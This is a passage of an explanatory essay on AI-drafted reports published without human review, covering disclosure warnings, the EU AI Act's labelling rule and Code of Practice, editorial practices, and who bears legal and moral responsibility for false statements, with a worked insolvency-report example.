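Still, a reader who knows that nobody has checked a report can decide what to use it for. An editor may want the 2025 scenarios for their ideas, while a lawyer who needs a fact for a contract can look elsewhere. Without the warning, the same report would often be released anyway, and neither reader could choose sensibly.

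The warning helps more when it is specific. Suppose a planner relies on ten claims in a report, assuming that 1 per cent of its claims are false, and then learns that the true figure is 3 per cent. The difference hardly matters for any single claim, but the chance that all ten are true falls from 90 to 74 per cent (0.97¹⁰ instead of 0.99¹⁰), which could be reason enough to look them up. The planner can't make this calculation from a warning of "some hallucinations and errors". A publisher that doesn't know the error rate can still name the parts that nobody has compared with their sources, and supply those sources.

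### A model preface

On the cover of the unreviewed version of the invented damp report, the department would print a single sentence: "AI wrote this report, and nobody has checked whether it is right." The department accepts responsibility for publishing the findings but doesn't vouch for them.

> An AI agent wrote everything in this report except this page. Joan Pickering, the director of housing, gave it a one-paragraph prompt and the inspection records for the city's 1,200 flats, and we are publishing its first draft unchanged. Software checked the spelling and confirmed that the links open. Martin Lyle, our press officer, searched the text for tenants' names and found none. Nobody has compared the figures with the inspection records, read the research that the report cites, or considered whether the recommendations make sense. We don't know how many mistakes it contains. Please don't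 use this report to decide on repairs or rehousing. If you rent one of the flats, you can ask the housing office for your own inspection record and compare it with this report. The department is responsible for publishing this report. If you find a mistake, call Joan Pickering on 555 0142. She will answer within five working days, and we will list every correction on this page.

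## What must a human reviewer do under laws and house rules?

In the European Union, the housing department would have to print at least the first half of the sentence on its cover. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to say that nobody has checked it. They can leave out the disclosure if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

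The Act doesn't define human review. The best guide to the term's meaning is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission wrote them to help national regulators apply the Act.

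### Which texts need a label

The duty falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the AI system and decides what to use it for. Employees don't count as separate deployers, so the deployer of the damp report would be the housing department, not the analyst who typed the prompt. An organisation outside the EU must also comply if it foresees that people in the EU will use the text.

A text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. To fall under the rule, it must also communicate knowledge, opinions or facts on a subject that merits public debate. The Commission interprets this broadly to include public services, health, the environment and the economy. Its examples include a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council, a listed company's reports to investors and a storm warning on social media. Fantasy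 novels, ordinary product descriptions and news summaries that a chatbot writes for one user fall outside the rule.

It is less clear who must label a consultancy report. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. A city that published a consultant's AI-written report could claim that it isn't one either. The consultant is a deployer, but could argue that it wrote the text for a client and not for the public. If a regulator accepted both arguments, nobody would have to label the report, even though consultancies have already given governments reports with invented sources. The city could guard against this with a contract that requires the consultant to either review the text properly or label it.

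### What counts as human review

The Commission defines human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Reviewers must at least check the facts. They need no particular qualification, but their knowledge must concern the subject of the text. For example, an analyst who works with the inspection records could review the damp report, but a press officer who writes well probably couldn't.

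The alternative is editorial control, which means that a responsible editor or editorial body has the authority to approve, change or reject the substance of the text, and uses it on substantive grounds, such as whether the facts are right and the sources trustworthy. An editor-in-chief who could have rejected a report but never looked at it has not exercised editorial control.

The guidelines exclude several common kinds of checking:

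- Spell-checking and grammatical correction don't count, nor do other purely formal or procedural checks.
- A second AI system can't be the reviewer, even if a person then corrects the grammar.
- Cursory approval doesn't count if the person approving never engaged with the substance.
- Having an editorial policy is not enough if nobody applied it to the text.

These exclusions fit the evidence on fluent drafts and AI reviewers fairly well. Excluding automated review presumably doesn't stop a reviewer from using software to find dead links or recalculate percentages, as long as a person examines the substance.

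The standard doesn't specify how much checking is enough. Someone who checks only 20 of the damp report's 200 claims has still checked facts, but could easily miss every false claim. One of the Commission's examples of adequate review is a public official who approves an AI-generated safety warning before it goes out. Reading a three-sentence warning is almost the same task as checking it, but an official could approve a 40-page report without having checked anything.

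The minimum also does not cover omissions, such as a failure to mention last year's roof survey. A reviewer who examines the substance ought to ask what is missing, but an organisation that aims only for the minimum will probably check only the facts on the page.

If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after sign-off, the exception no longer applies. Suppose two analysts spend a week checking the damp report, and the press officer then asks a chatbot to shorten it. The chatbot changes "fans may reduce damp" to "fans reduce damp", and the department now has to label the report. A second human review of the new wording should restore the exception.

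Organisations may not notice that a late change is substantive. Deloitte's team regarded AI's work on its citations as a publishing task, yet the finished report cited a book that doesn't exist. The safest order is to finish all the AI work, including footnotes and layout, before a person checks the exact file that will be published.

Editorial responsibility is a separate condition and covers both the review and the publication. It can lie with an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company, so the responsible party need not be the reviewer. Liability for any harm the text causes is a different question. The public should be able to easily find the name and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or office. These details can go in a website's terms and conditions, but the AI label cannot, because readers would be too likely to miss it there.

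### Applying the test to four texts

Neither of the reports on AI and journalism needs a label under this law, because both came out before August 2026. The rule depends on the date of publication, so it covers a text that AI wrote in July and an organisation published in September. The results below assume that both reports came out today and reached readers in the EU. The sustainability report and the memo are invented examples.

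| Text | Published to inform the public? | Human review? | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's executive summary, 2024 | Yes | Only if the light edit included checking the facts | No, if it did |
| AI-written journalism report, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Listed company's sustainability report | Yes | Yes, if competent staff check the substance | No, unless AI changes the substance afterwards |
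| Internal memo | No | Makes no difference | No |

Caswell and Fang were competent to review GPT-4's summary, but they describe a light edit, which doesn't show whether they compared the summary with the report. If they did, the exception would apply even though the summary left out the 20 invited guests, because the law requires a review but not a perfect result. If they only improved the wording, they would need a label that readers see no later than the text. They put their disclosure note below the summary, which may be too late for someone who starts at the top.

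The 2025 report clearly fails the test, since nobody examined its substance and the agent's critique of its own project is an automated review. Caswell's preface would probably inform readers who start on the first page. But the guidelines also call for later disclosures, where possible, if readers are likely to start partway through. A line at the foot of every page would meet this expectation.

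A sustainability report, for example, can qualify for the exception, according to the Commission, if professionals in a relevant function, such as compliance, have reviewed it. Suppose the AI draft states that the company's emissions fell by 12 per cent. A compliance officer who confirms that the report has all the mandatory headings has made only a formal check, and she would need to compare the figure with the fuel records to check the fact. If she also asks why emissions fell, she may learn that the company sold a factory, which investors would want to know before crediting the fall to its new boilers.

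The memo needs no label because an organisation's internal texts are not published. It is still no less important than the others, since a false figure in a memo to the board could lead the board to close a factory. If the company later posts the memo on its website and the subject is of public interest, the company has to apply the test then.

This rule doesn't cover most police reports either, because police don't normally publish them. The American state laws on AI-drafted police reports instead require the officer to vouch for the text.

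### Records and fines

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drawn up by independent experts, sets out one way of complying. A signatory that wants to publish reviewed AI texts without labels must have a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. The policy must also give an overview of the procedures and staff assigned to review. The signatory doesn't have to record who reviewed a particular text, when, or what they found.

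The first draft was stricter and would have required logs that named the human reviewer and gave the date of approval, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. News organisations already subject to media regulation or self-regulation may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that other publishers have to set up a process if they don't have one.

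For texts that need a label, signatories make the letters "AI" the label's main visual element and put it where readers will see it at once, such as near the headline. They may label only the part that AI wrote. The label shows a text's origin and, according to the Code's preamble, isn't meant to indicate whether the text is trustworthy.

By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the part of the Code that covers published text, according to the European Commission (2026). They include the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania, both of which publish reports, and the Lithuanian news outlets 15min, Delfi and Lrytas. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed only the other part, which covers technically marking their systems' output. The law still applies to any texts they publish for readers in the EU.

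Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and may count their efforts in their favour when setting a fine, but signing the Code doesn't prove compliance. An organisation that hasn't signed must show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. Anyone who believes an organisation has broken the rule can complain to the authorities.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower amount applies, so a publisher with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. EU institutions can face fines of up to €750,000. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a city housing department that breaks the rule might not be fined at all.

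### AI laboratories

AI laboratories have the best access to the technology and often use it on their own documents. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, launched a blog called "Claude Explains". Claude wrote drafts, and subject specialists and editors revised them. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that these people added insights, practical examples and context, according to an account on Slashdot. Tom's Guide's *I just read Claude’s new blog* reported, however, that the homepage described a place where "Claude is writing on every topic under the sun".

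The blog was therefore closer to an edited draft than to an unreviewed one, and its homepage understated what people had done. Organisations usually have more reason to understate AI's share. *Anthropic Discontinues Blog from AI Chatbot Claude* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that users complained they couldn't tell who was writing. Anthropic closed the blog in June 2025.

Anthropic's description still doesn't show how well people checked the posts. An engineer could add a useful example to an article about code without running the code Claude had written. In the process the spokesperson described, people had to improve the draft, but the EU's guidelines require them to check its facts. Many of the posts might not have needed a label anyway, since advice on maintaining software isn't really a matter of public debate.

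Laboratories also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the tests it underwent, and risk reports, which make the company's case about how dangerous its models are. Governments and customers may rely on these documents, so mistakes in them matter more than mistakes in a blog. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report states that Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This disclosure is helpful, but readers can't learn from it who drafted the report or who compared its figures with the test results.

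The published report also redacts an incident that Claude had read and judged. A model's opinion may be useful, particularly if the company can't show the material to outsiders, but under the EU's guidelines it would be an automated review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but didn't. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary, recommends that the trust request one next time.

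Anthropic had given outsiders a larger role in an earlier report, its February 2026 risk report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one section and received some unpublished material. In that section, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk could still be very low, but METR had checked whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, which a fact-checker might never do.

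None of this amounts to a general rule about what a person must do before a laboratory publishes a document. A system card could easily include a note such as "Claude drafted chapters 2 to 4, and two researchers compared every figure with the test logs." Readers would then know which parts people had worked on, and the researchers would know in advance what they had to do.

### Newsrooms and a journal publisher

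In guidance issued in August 2023, the Associated Press told staff to treat anything a generative AI tool produced as unvetted source material, and not to use such tools to create publishable content. Reporters therefore had to check a chatbot's claims as they would check a tip from a stranger. This is a good way to resist automation bias, because a reporter who treats the text as a tip starts by asking where it came from, while one who treats it as a draft may start by editing the wording.

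The same year, the Guardian said its journalists could include significant AI-generated elements only if there was a specific benefit, a person oversaw the work and a senior editor gave explicit permission. It also promised to be open with readers. Requiring permission is useful because it makes a senior editor decide whether AI belongs in the article. But the editor can give permission before the text exists, so somebody still has to check what the AI writes.

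Elsevier, one of the largest journal publishers, requires authors to verify that AI output is accurate, comprehensive and impartial, and to check its sources. They must also edit the material so that it reflects their own analysis. The requirement that output be comprehensive makes authors responsible for what the AI left out, which the EU's minimum of fact-checking does not clearly do.

Elsevier also expects authors to disclose AI use in preparing a manuscript, beyond basic grammar and spelling checks, even if they have reviewed every sentence. But under Article 50(4), a thorough review removes the need for a label. The two rules serve different readers. Someone deciding whether to trust a storm warning mainly needs to know that a competent person checked it, while a scientist reading a literature review may want to know how the authors produced it, so they can look for the weaknesses typical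 of that method. Elsevier's rule depends on authors being honest, however, and a journal editor usually can't see whether they opened the sources.

### The IPCC and the climate literature

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has more to gain from AI than most organisations that write reports. Its authors are scientists who assess published research for governments. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change cites more than 14,000 works, and no author could read all the relevant research. Scientists have discussed using AI to find this literature, synthesise it and explain the results to the public, and each use needs a different kind of review.

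Finding studies is probably the easiest use of AI to defend. In 2021 Max Callaghan and colleagues trained a language model on a sample that people had labelled by hand, then used it to identify and classify about 100,000 studies of the effects of climate change. The resulting map showed where evidence existed, not how good it was. Wrongly including a paper does little harm because an author who opens it will put it aside, but nobody will open a paper that was wrongly excluded. Reviewers therefore need to sample the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones.

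Synthesis is harder. IPCC authors attach phrases such as "high confidence" to their findings after weighing the quality and amount of the evidence and how far it agrees. A language model can produce the same phrase because similar sentences in earlier reports contain it. To review that sentence properly, a specialist would have to weigh the studies again, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save. In 2024 Veruska Muccione and colleagues argued for combining AI with expert knowledge in global environmental assessments, an arrangement that would leave such judgements to people.

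Saeid Vaghefi and colleagues built ChatClimate, a chatbot that answers questions using the IPCC's reports. In 2023, IPCC authors on the team scored its answers to a set of test questions and found that a version combining the reports with information from GPT-4's training was the most accurate. This was a review of the system, but nobody reads each answer before a user does, so a farmer who asks about drought may receive one that no scientist has seen.

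The IPCC's ordinary procedures require far more human review than the EU does. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. Review editors make sure that the authors properly consider all substantive comments, of which there were more than 78,000 for the 2021 report. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. These people would catch many errors in an AI-written paragraph, but the authors are still responsible for assessing the literature, and comments on a draft can't make up for their not having read the studies behind it.

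### Do these rules reward paperwork?

A publisher could meet the Code of Practice's documentation requirements and still release texts that nobody has examined. It needs a policy, a named person and an overview of its staff, but no evidence of any particular review. Since regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, a company with a polished policy may look better to them than a small publisher whose editor checks every source but keeps no records. Publishers may also be tempted to claim a review that didn't happen, because reviewed texts don't need a label and labels tend to lower readers' trust.

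While the Code was still a draft, the law firm HSF Kramer anticipated that publishers would need documented procedures as evidence of human oversight, which would make informal review harder to rely on (*Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act*, 2026). The final Code calls for procedures, but they are evidence only of what people were supposed to do.

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, defends the EU's approach by comparing it to a maths teacher who asks to see a pupil's working to check whether the pupil understood the problem or guessed. This is a good argument for keeping records, but it counts against the Code, because a publisher's description of its review policy doesn't show how it reviewed a particular report.

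The guidelines offer a stronger reply because they expressly exclude cursory approval and the mere existence of a policy. A company that skips the review therefore breaks the law however good its documents are. A regulator can also test the overview of staff. Suppose a publisher releases 20 AI-drafted reports a month, each with 200 claims. At four minutes per claim, a full check would take about 267 hours. Suppose also that its policy assigns one person to review for one day a week, or about 35 hours a month. That person could check at most about an eighth of the claims, so the regulator would have good reason to ask which ones were checked.

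Bringing back the logs from the first draft would be of limited help, because a name and a date show only that someone signed off the report. The director who corrected one street name could supply both. Full records of every review would also burden small publishers, and in a newsroom they might reveal confidential sources. Garina (2026) concludes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that much will depend on how the authorities interpret the rules and assess compliance.

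The critics are right that the Code asks for too little evidence, but the underlying legal test is sound. Publishers outside journalism could reasonably keep a short record for each report that lists the claims someone checked, the sources they used and the mistakes they found. For the damp report, one line might read: "Damp flats: draft gives 240; recount from inspection records gives 180; corrected." Someone could invent that line, but a regulator could check it by asking for the inspection records and counting the flats.

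## Who answers for a report that nobody reviewed?

A city that puts the right label on an unreviewed damp report has complied with the AI Act, but it may still have to answer for the contents. Suppose the report blames the damp in one block on a roofing firm that never worked there. Someone should explain how the mistake got in, someone should correct it and tell the report's readers, and someone may have to compensate the firm for lost contracts. Someone may also deserve blame. The explanation, correction, compensation and blame can each fall to a different party.

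The five main candidates are the person who wrote the prompts, the organisation that issued the report, the client who commissioned it, the company that developed the AI, and the reader who relied on the report without checking it. The AI could draft an explanation or a correction, but it has no money or legal standing, so nobody can sue it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that we cannot justly hold anyone responsible for what some machines do. He reasoned that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. The manual of an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, responsibility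 returns to the manufacturer.

A machine that learns while it works upsets this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would learn in that building, and the operator only switched it on.

An AI-written report resembles the lift in that nobody chose the false sentence and the developer couldn't have predicted it. But people can examine a report before they release it or let software release it, whereas a lift moves before anyone can check what it will do. Whoever controls the release can therefore prevent the harm, even without controlling the writing.

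Matthias considers human checking in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejects it because the program is meant for places with no expert, and adds that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. This is true of a remote clinic but not of most reports, because an organisation can save weeks of drafting and still have someone spend two days checking. Less convincingly, he also counts supervision as impossible when the obstacle is economic. Cost can be a good reason to skip a review, but skipping it is then a decision somebody made by weighing the cost against the risk, and others can judge that decision.

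Philosophers call the more general reply "tracing". A drunk driver may have almost no control when he crashes, but we blame him because he had control when he started drinking. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend this idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the same book that inspired Matthias's notion of control. Similarly, a publisher who couldn't have predicted a particular false sentence may be to blame for deciding to publish 200 claims that nobody had checked.

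Manuel Vargas objected in 2005 that tracing often leads back to a moment when the person couldn't have foreseen the result. That is a serious problem when a habit formed at 15 causes harm at 40, but a much smaller one here. A publisher needs to foresee only that an unchecked report may contain false statements about real companies, and anyone who has used a language model knows that.

Tracing doesn't close the gap completely. Two competent analysts might open every source and still pass a false figure because an official register was wrong. Nobody would deserve blame, but the publisher could explain and correct the error, and the law might still hold it liable. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is for reports.

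### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worries about people being blamed for failures they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who protects an automated system, and the people who designed and ran it, by absorbing the blame when the system fails.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. A reviewer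 who gets a fluent 40-page draft without its sources is in a similar position to the operators, since everything they can see looks normal.

Elish opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber settled with members of the victim's family, and prosecutors decided a year later that the company wasn't criminally liable. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, the only criminal conviction in the case.

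Some people who sign reports have plenty of control, so the idea of a crumple zone doesn't always apply. A director who has a free afternoon, the inspection records and the power to delay publication can't fairly call herself a crumple zone if she signs without reading, but an assistant who must approve 15 reports by noon has a much stronger case. It makes sense to ask whether the person who signed had the time, the sources and the authority to stop the release, and if not, who decided that they would have to sign without them.

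### Contract and negligent misstatement

Courts can decide who pays without first settling the philosophical questions about responsibility. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on AI in July 2026, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the taskforce expects the businesses involved to keep allocating liability among themselves mainly by contract. The statement isn't binding, but courts are likely to consider it.

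A client who commissioned a report has the simplest claim. In England, a business that sells a service must normally carry it out with reasonable care and skill, even if the contract doesn't mention this. A consultancy that delivered unchecked AI text would have to show that reasonable care didn't require checking, which would be difficult unless the client had agreed to an unreviewed report. Many disputes never reach a judge. Deloitte's dispute with the Australian government, for example, led to a partial refund.

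Readers who have no contract with the publisher may be able to sue for negligent misstatement. In the leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank whether a client was good for its debts, received a favourable answer and lost money when the client failed. The House of Lords held that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility". In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the Lords limited the duty further. They held that auditors did not owe it to investors who used a company's audited accounts to decide whether to buy its shares, because that was not the purpose of the audit.

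A publisher's liability therefore depends heavily on the report's purpose and warnings. A publisher that writes a report to guide lenders' decisions is more exposed to claims than one whose general survey happens to reach a bank. A plain statement that nobody has checked the report could defeat a reader's claim, though English courts can disregard an unreasonable disclaimer.

At least one tribunal has held a company liable for AI text. Air Canada's website chatbot told a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision was on a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but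 its reasoning would apply just as well to a report on the airline's website.

### Defamation by AI-generated text

The people a report describes usually have no contract with its publisher and haven't relied on the report, so their natural claim is defamation. Most of the court cases about false AI text are defamation cases.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) attributes the result to ChatGPT's warnings about errors and to the journalist's admission that he hadn't believed the output. The court also found that OpenAI was not negligent. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, an expert testified that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such mistakes.

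This ruling would be of little help to the publisher of an unreviewed report. The journalist had reason to doubt the chatbot he was using, and no third person thought worse of Walters. Subscribers to a market report, however, pay for it because they expect to believe it.

A regional court in Munich took a stricter view in May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had associated a publishing house and a related company with subscription scams run by other firms, though none of the linked web pages did so. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, reasoning that only Google could influence the AI's algorithms and that it could have compared each summary with the pages behind it. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are normally still liable for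 a statement even if others can disprove it.

The Munich court was also concerned that the publishers might have no remedy if Google were responsible only for obvious violations. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusation. Matthias infers from the lack of control that nobody may be responsible, whereas the court treated the lack of any other defendant as a reason to hold Google responsible.

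But the ruling is an injunction, so Google has to stop making the statements. The court awarded no damages. German law doesn't require fault for an injunction, so the court didn't have to decide whether anyone at Google was to blame. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor, who reported the case for the broadcaster DW.

German courts don't entirely agree. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that four days later a Berlin court declined to treat similar summaries as the search operator's own statements, because users understand that the information comes from other websites. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings may be compatible. In the autumn, a court in Aachen ordered Google to stop attributing another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor had reported the error the day he learned of it, but Google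 had declined to act, according to Pfitzer's *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026).

Even the Berlin reasoning would hardly protect a firm that sells an AI-written report as its own research. The firm chose the subject, named the report and sent it to its customers, whereas a search engine answers questions that nobody at the search company has seen.

### Does checking a report increase the risk?

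The UK taskforce suggests that people count as publishers of an AI's defamatory statement if they took part in publishing it or authorised it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), this is more likely if they manually review the output or deliberately use the AI to publish statements to the public as part of their business. Enyo Law states more firmly that anyone who manually reviews the text will be liable as an editor.

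This might give an individual employee a reason not to review, since a junior analyst could become a defendant by checking a draft and might avoid that by never opening it. But an organisation that uses AI to produce reports for the public already meets the second test, so it gains nothing by skipping the review and loses the chance to remove the false statement.

An unread report may even be harder to defend. English law protects publishers who reasonably believed that publishing a statement was in the public interest. If nobody at the firm knew the statement existed, it seems nobody there could have believed this. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) similarly predicts that the usual defences will fail for fabricated statements, because an AI can't prove that it believed anything.

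### Duties that nobody can hand over

Under English law, someone with a non-delegable duty remains responsible for it however carefully they choose someone else to do the work. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that a school could owe such a duty to a pupil who suffered a serious brain injury in a swimming lesson run by a contractor. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of a hospital trust whose AI diagnostic tool has a defect. The trust can't avoid liability to the patient by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute.

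Such duties are rare. A hospital that let AI write discharge instructions without a doctor reading them would probably have one, but a publisher of market reports probably wouldn't.

Lawyers and other professionals have a related obligation to take reasonable care over work done in their name. Enyo Law notes that failing to check an AI's output effectively can be negligent. In 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and emphasised that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources. By the same reasoning, a solicitor can't leave the checking to software.

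### What the courts have not decided

No court appears to have awarded damages yet for a false statement in a full-length AI report that nobody had reviewed. The existing decisions mostly concern chatbots and search summaries, and several are limited to injunctions or early procedural questions.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue his suit against Google, whose chatbot allegedly accused him of sexual assault. The judge left the new legal issues for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In another suit, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI falsely told them the state had sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The harm alleged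 there is closer than in most such complaints to the harm a false market report could do.

American courts also have to decide whether Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post, applies to AI output. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that it doesn't cover accusations a company's own AI creates. This seems right when the AI invents an accusation, but may be less clear when it exaggerates a real one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes such a case. A court had found that Sergii Grybniak sold unregistered securities, and the AI outputs allegedly stated that a court had also found him responsible for deception.

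No English court has decided whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a person or company, according to Enyo Law. The EU proposed a directive on AI liability and then dropped it. In July 2026, Delaware officials announced a plan to give legal personality to firms that run autonomously, Claims Journal reports. If such a firm issued a false report, the victim could sue it, but the firm might have little money, and there might be no person who could explain what had happened.

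### Why an AI can't be the author

Journals use authorship partly to settle in advance who answers for a paper. After several papers listed ChatGPT as an author in early 2023, *Nature* and *Science* both ruled this out. The Committee on Publication Ethics points out that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a work, declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. An editor who learns that a figure is wrong needs to write to someone who can find the data and agree to a correction.

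If AI wrote a paper and nobody revised it, no person meets the medical journal editors' standard for authorship either. A journal that applies the standard strictly would have to refuse the paper, even if every sentence were true.

American copyright law also requires a human author, but for a different purpose. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The US Copyright Office had concluded in January that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output to be its author. Under this rule, nobody owns the unedited text of a report like the 2025 journalism report, however much thought went into its 12 prompts. The prompts may be original enough for copyright, but that copyright wouldn't cover what the agent wrote.

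Copyright can protect a person's edits to AI material, and their selection and arrangement of it, if they are creative enough. In 2023 the Copyright Office applied this to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images from the AI program Midjourney. It protected the text, which Kris Kashtanova had written, and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images. If a person writes a preface to an AI-written report, the copyright in the preface belongs to that person or their employer, but it doesn't cover the AI text.

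Under this rule, an analyst who rewords every sentence of the damp report without opening a source may acquire copyright in the new wording, but one who spends a week confirming that every claim is correct acquires none. Changing the number of damp flats from 240 to 180 doesn't give the analyst copyright either, because copyright doesn't cover facts.

Lack of ownership is no defence to a claim for harm. A firm that can't stop others from copying its AI-written report can still be liable for defaming somebody in it, and so can any competitor that copies the false passage.

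### A false report of insolvency

The next example has a close precedent from long before language models. In 1976 the credit-reporting agency Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old student, whom the agency paid to read court filings, had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the company's. The agency usually checked such information with the business concerned but didn't this time. A jury ordered the agency, not the student, to pay Greenmoss $350,000, most of it as punishment, and in 1985 the US Supreme Court let the award stand.

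Suppose an association of English lenders commissions a monthly market report from a research firm. An analyst at the firm writes the prompts. An AI agent researches and writes the report, then emails it to the association's members without anyone reading it first. The November issue states that a pump manufacturer is insolvent, but the insolvent company is a different one with a similar name. A bank reads the report and withdraws the manufacturer's £2 million overdraft. The manufacturer loses an order that would have earned £300,000 and pays £40,000 extra for a replacement loan.

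| Candidate | Explain | Correct | Pay | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who wrote the prompts | Yes, what she asked for | Should raise the alarm | Unlikely in practice | Depends on her instructions |
| Research firm | Yes, with the agent's log | Yes, to everyone who received it | Yes, most likely | Yes, for releasing it unread |
| Lenders' association | Yes, what it ordered | Should alert its members | Only if it endorsed or republished the report | Some, if it knew nobody checked |
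| AI developer | Only in general terms | Can't recall the emails | Unlikely | Some, if it promised reliability |
| Bank | Yes, why it acted | Should reconsider the overdraft | Depends on the loan agreement | Some, for not checking |

The manufacturer would probably sue the research firm for defamation. A company has to show that the statement caused serious financial loss or is likely to, and £340,000 should be enough. The firm can't prove that the statement was true. It also deliberately used AI to publish in the course of its business. A note that AI wrote the report might in theory make the statement less damaging, but the bank has already acted on the report.

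The analyst could be liable in principle if she took part in the publication, but the firm has more money and answers for its employees' wrongs. If the firm told her to send the reports out automatically, blaming her would shield it from blame for its own decision. But she would deserve much of the blame if she had ignored an instruction to have someone check every claim of insolvency.

The association could claim back some of its fee unless it had agreed to unreviewed work. Its position would be much worse if it had put its own logo on the report and assured members that experts had checked it.

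The developer is further removed from the report. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that a company that only licensed its model might count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication, but this developer can't retrieve a sent email. Strict liability for defective products won't help a claimant against the developer either. In England it covers AI only in physical products, and the new EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026 cover software but compensate only individuals. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers, so the developer would deserve more blame if it had advertised the agent as needing no supervision.

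The bank could have looked up the manufacturer in the free official company register within minutes. If the overdraft was repayable on demand, as many are, the bank was probably entitled to withdraw it even for a bad reason. If the bank had promised the credit for a fixed period, wrongly declaring the manufacturer insolvent could be a breach of contract.

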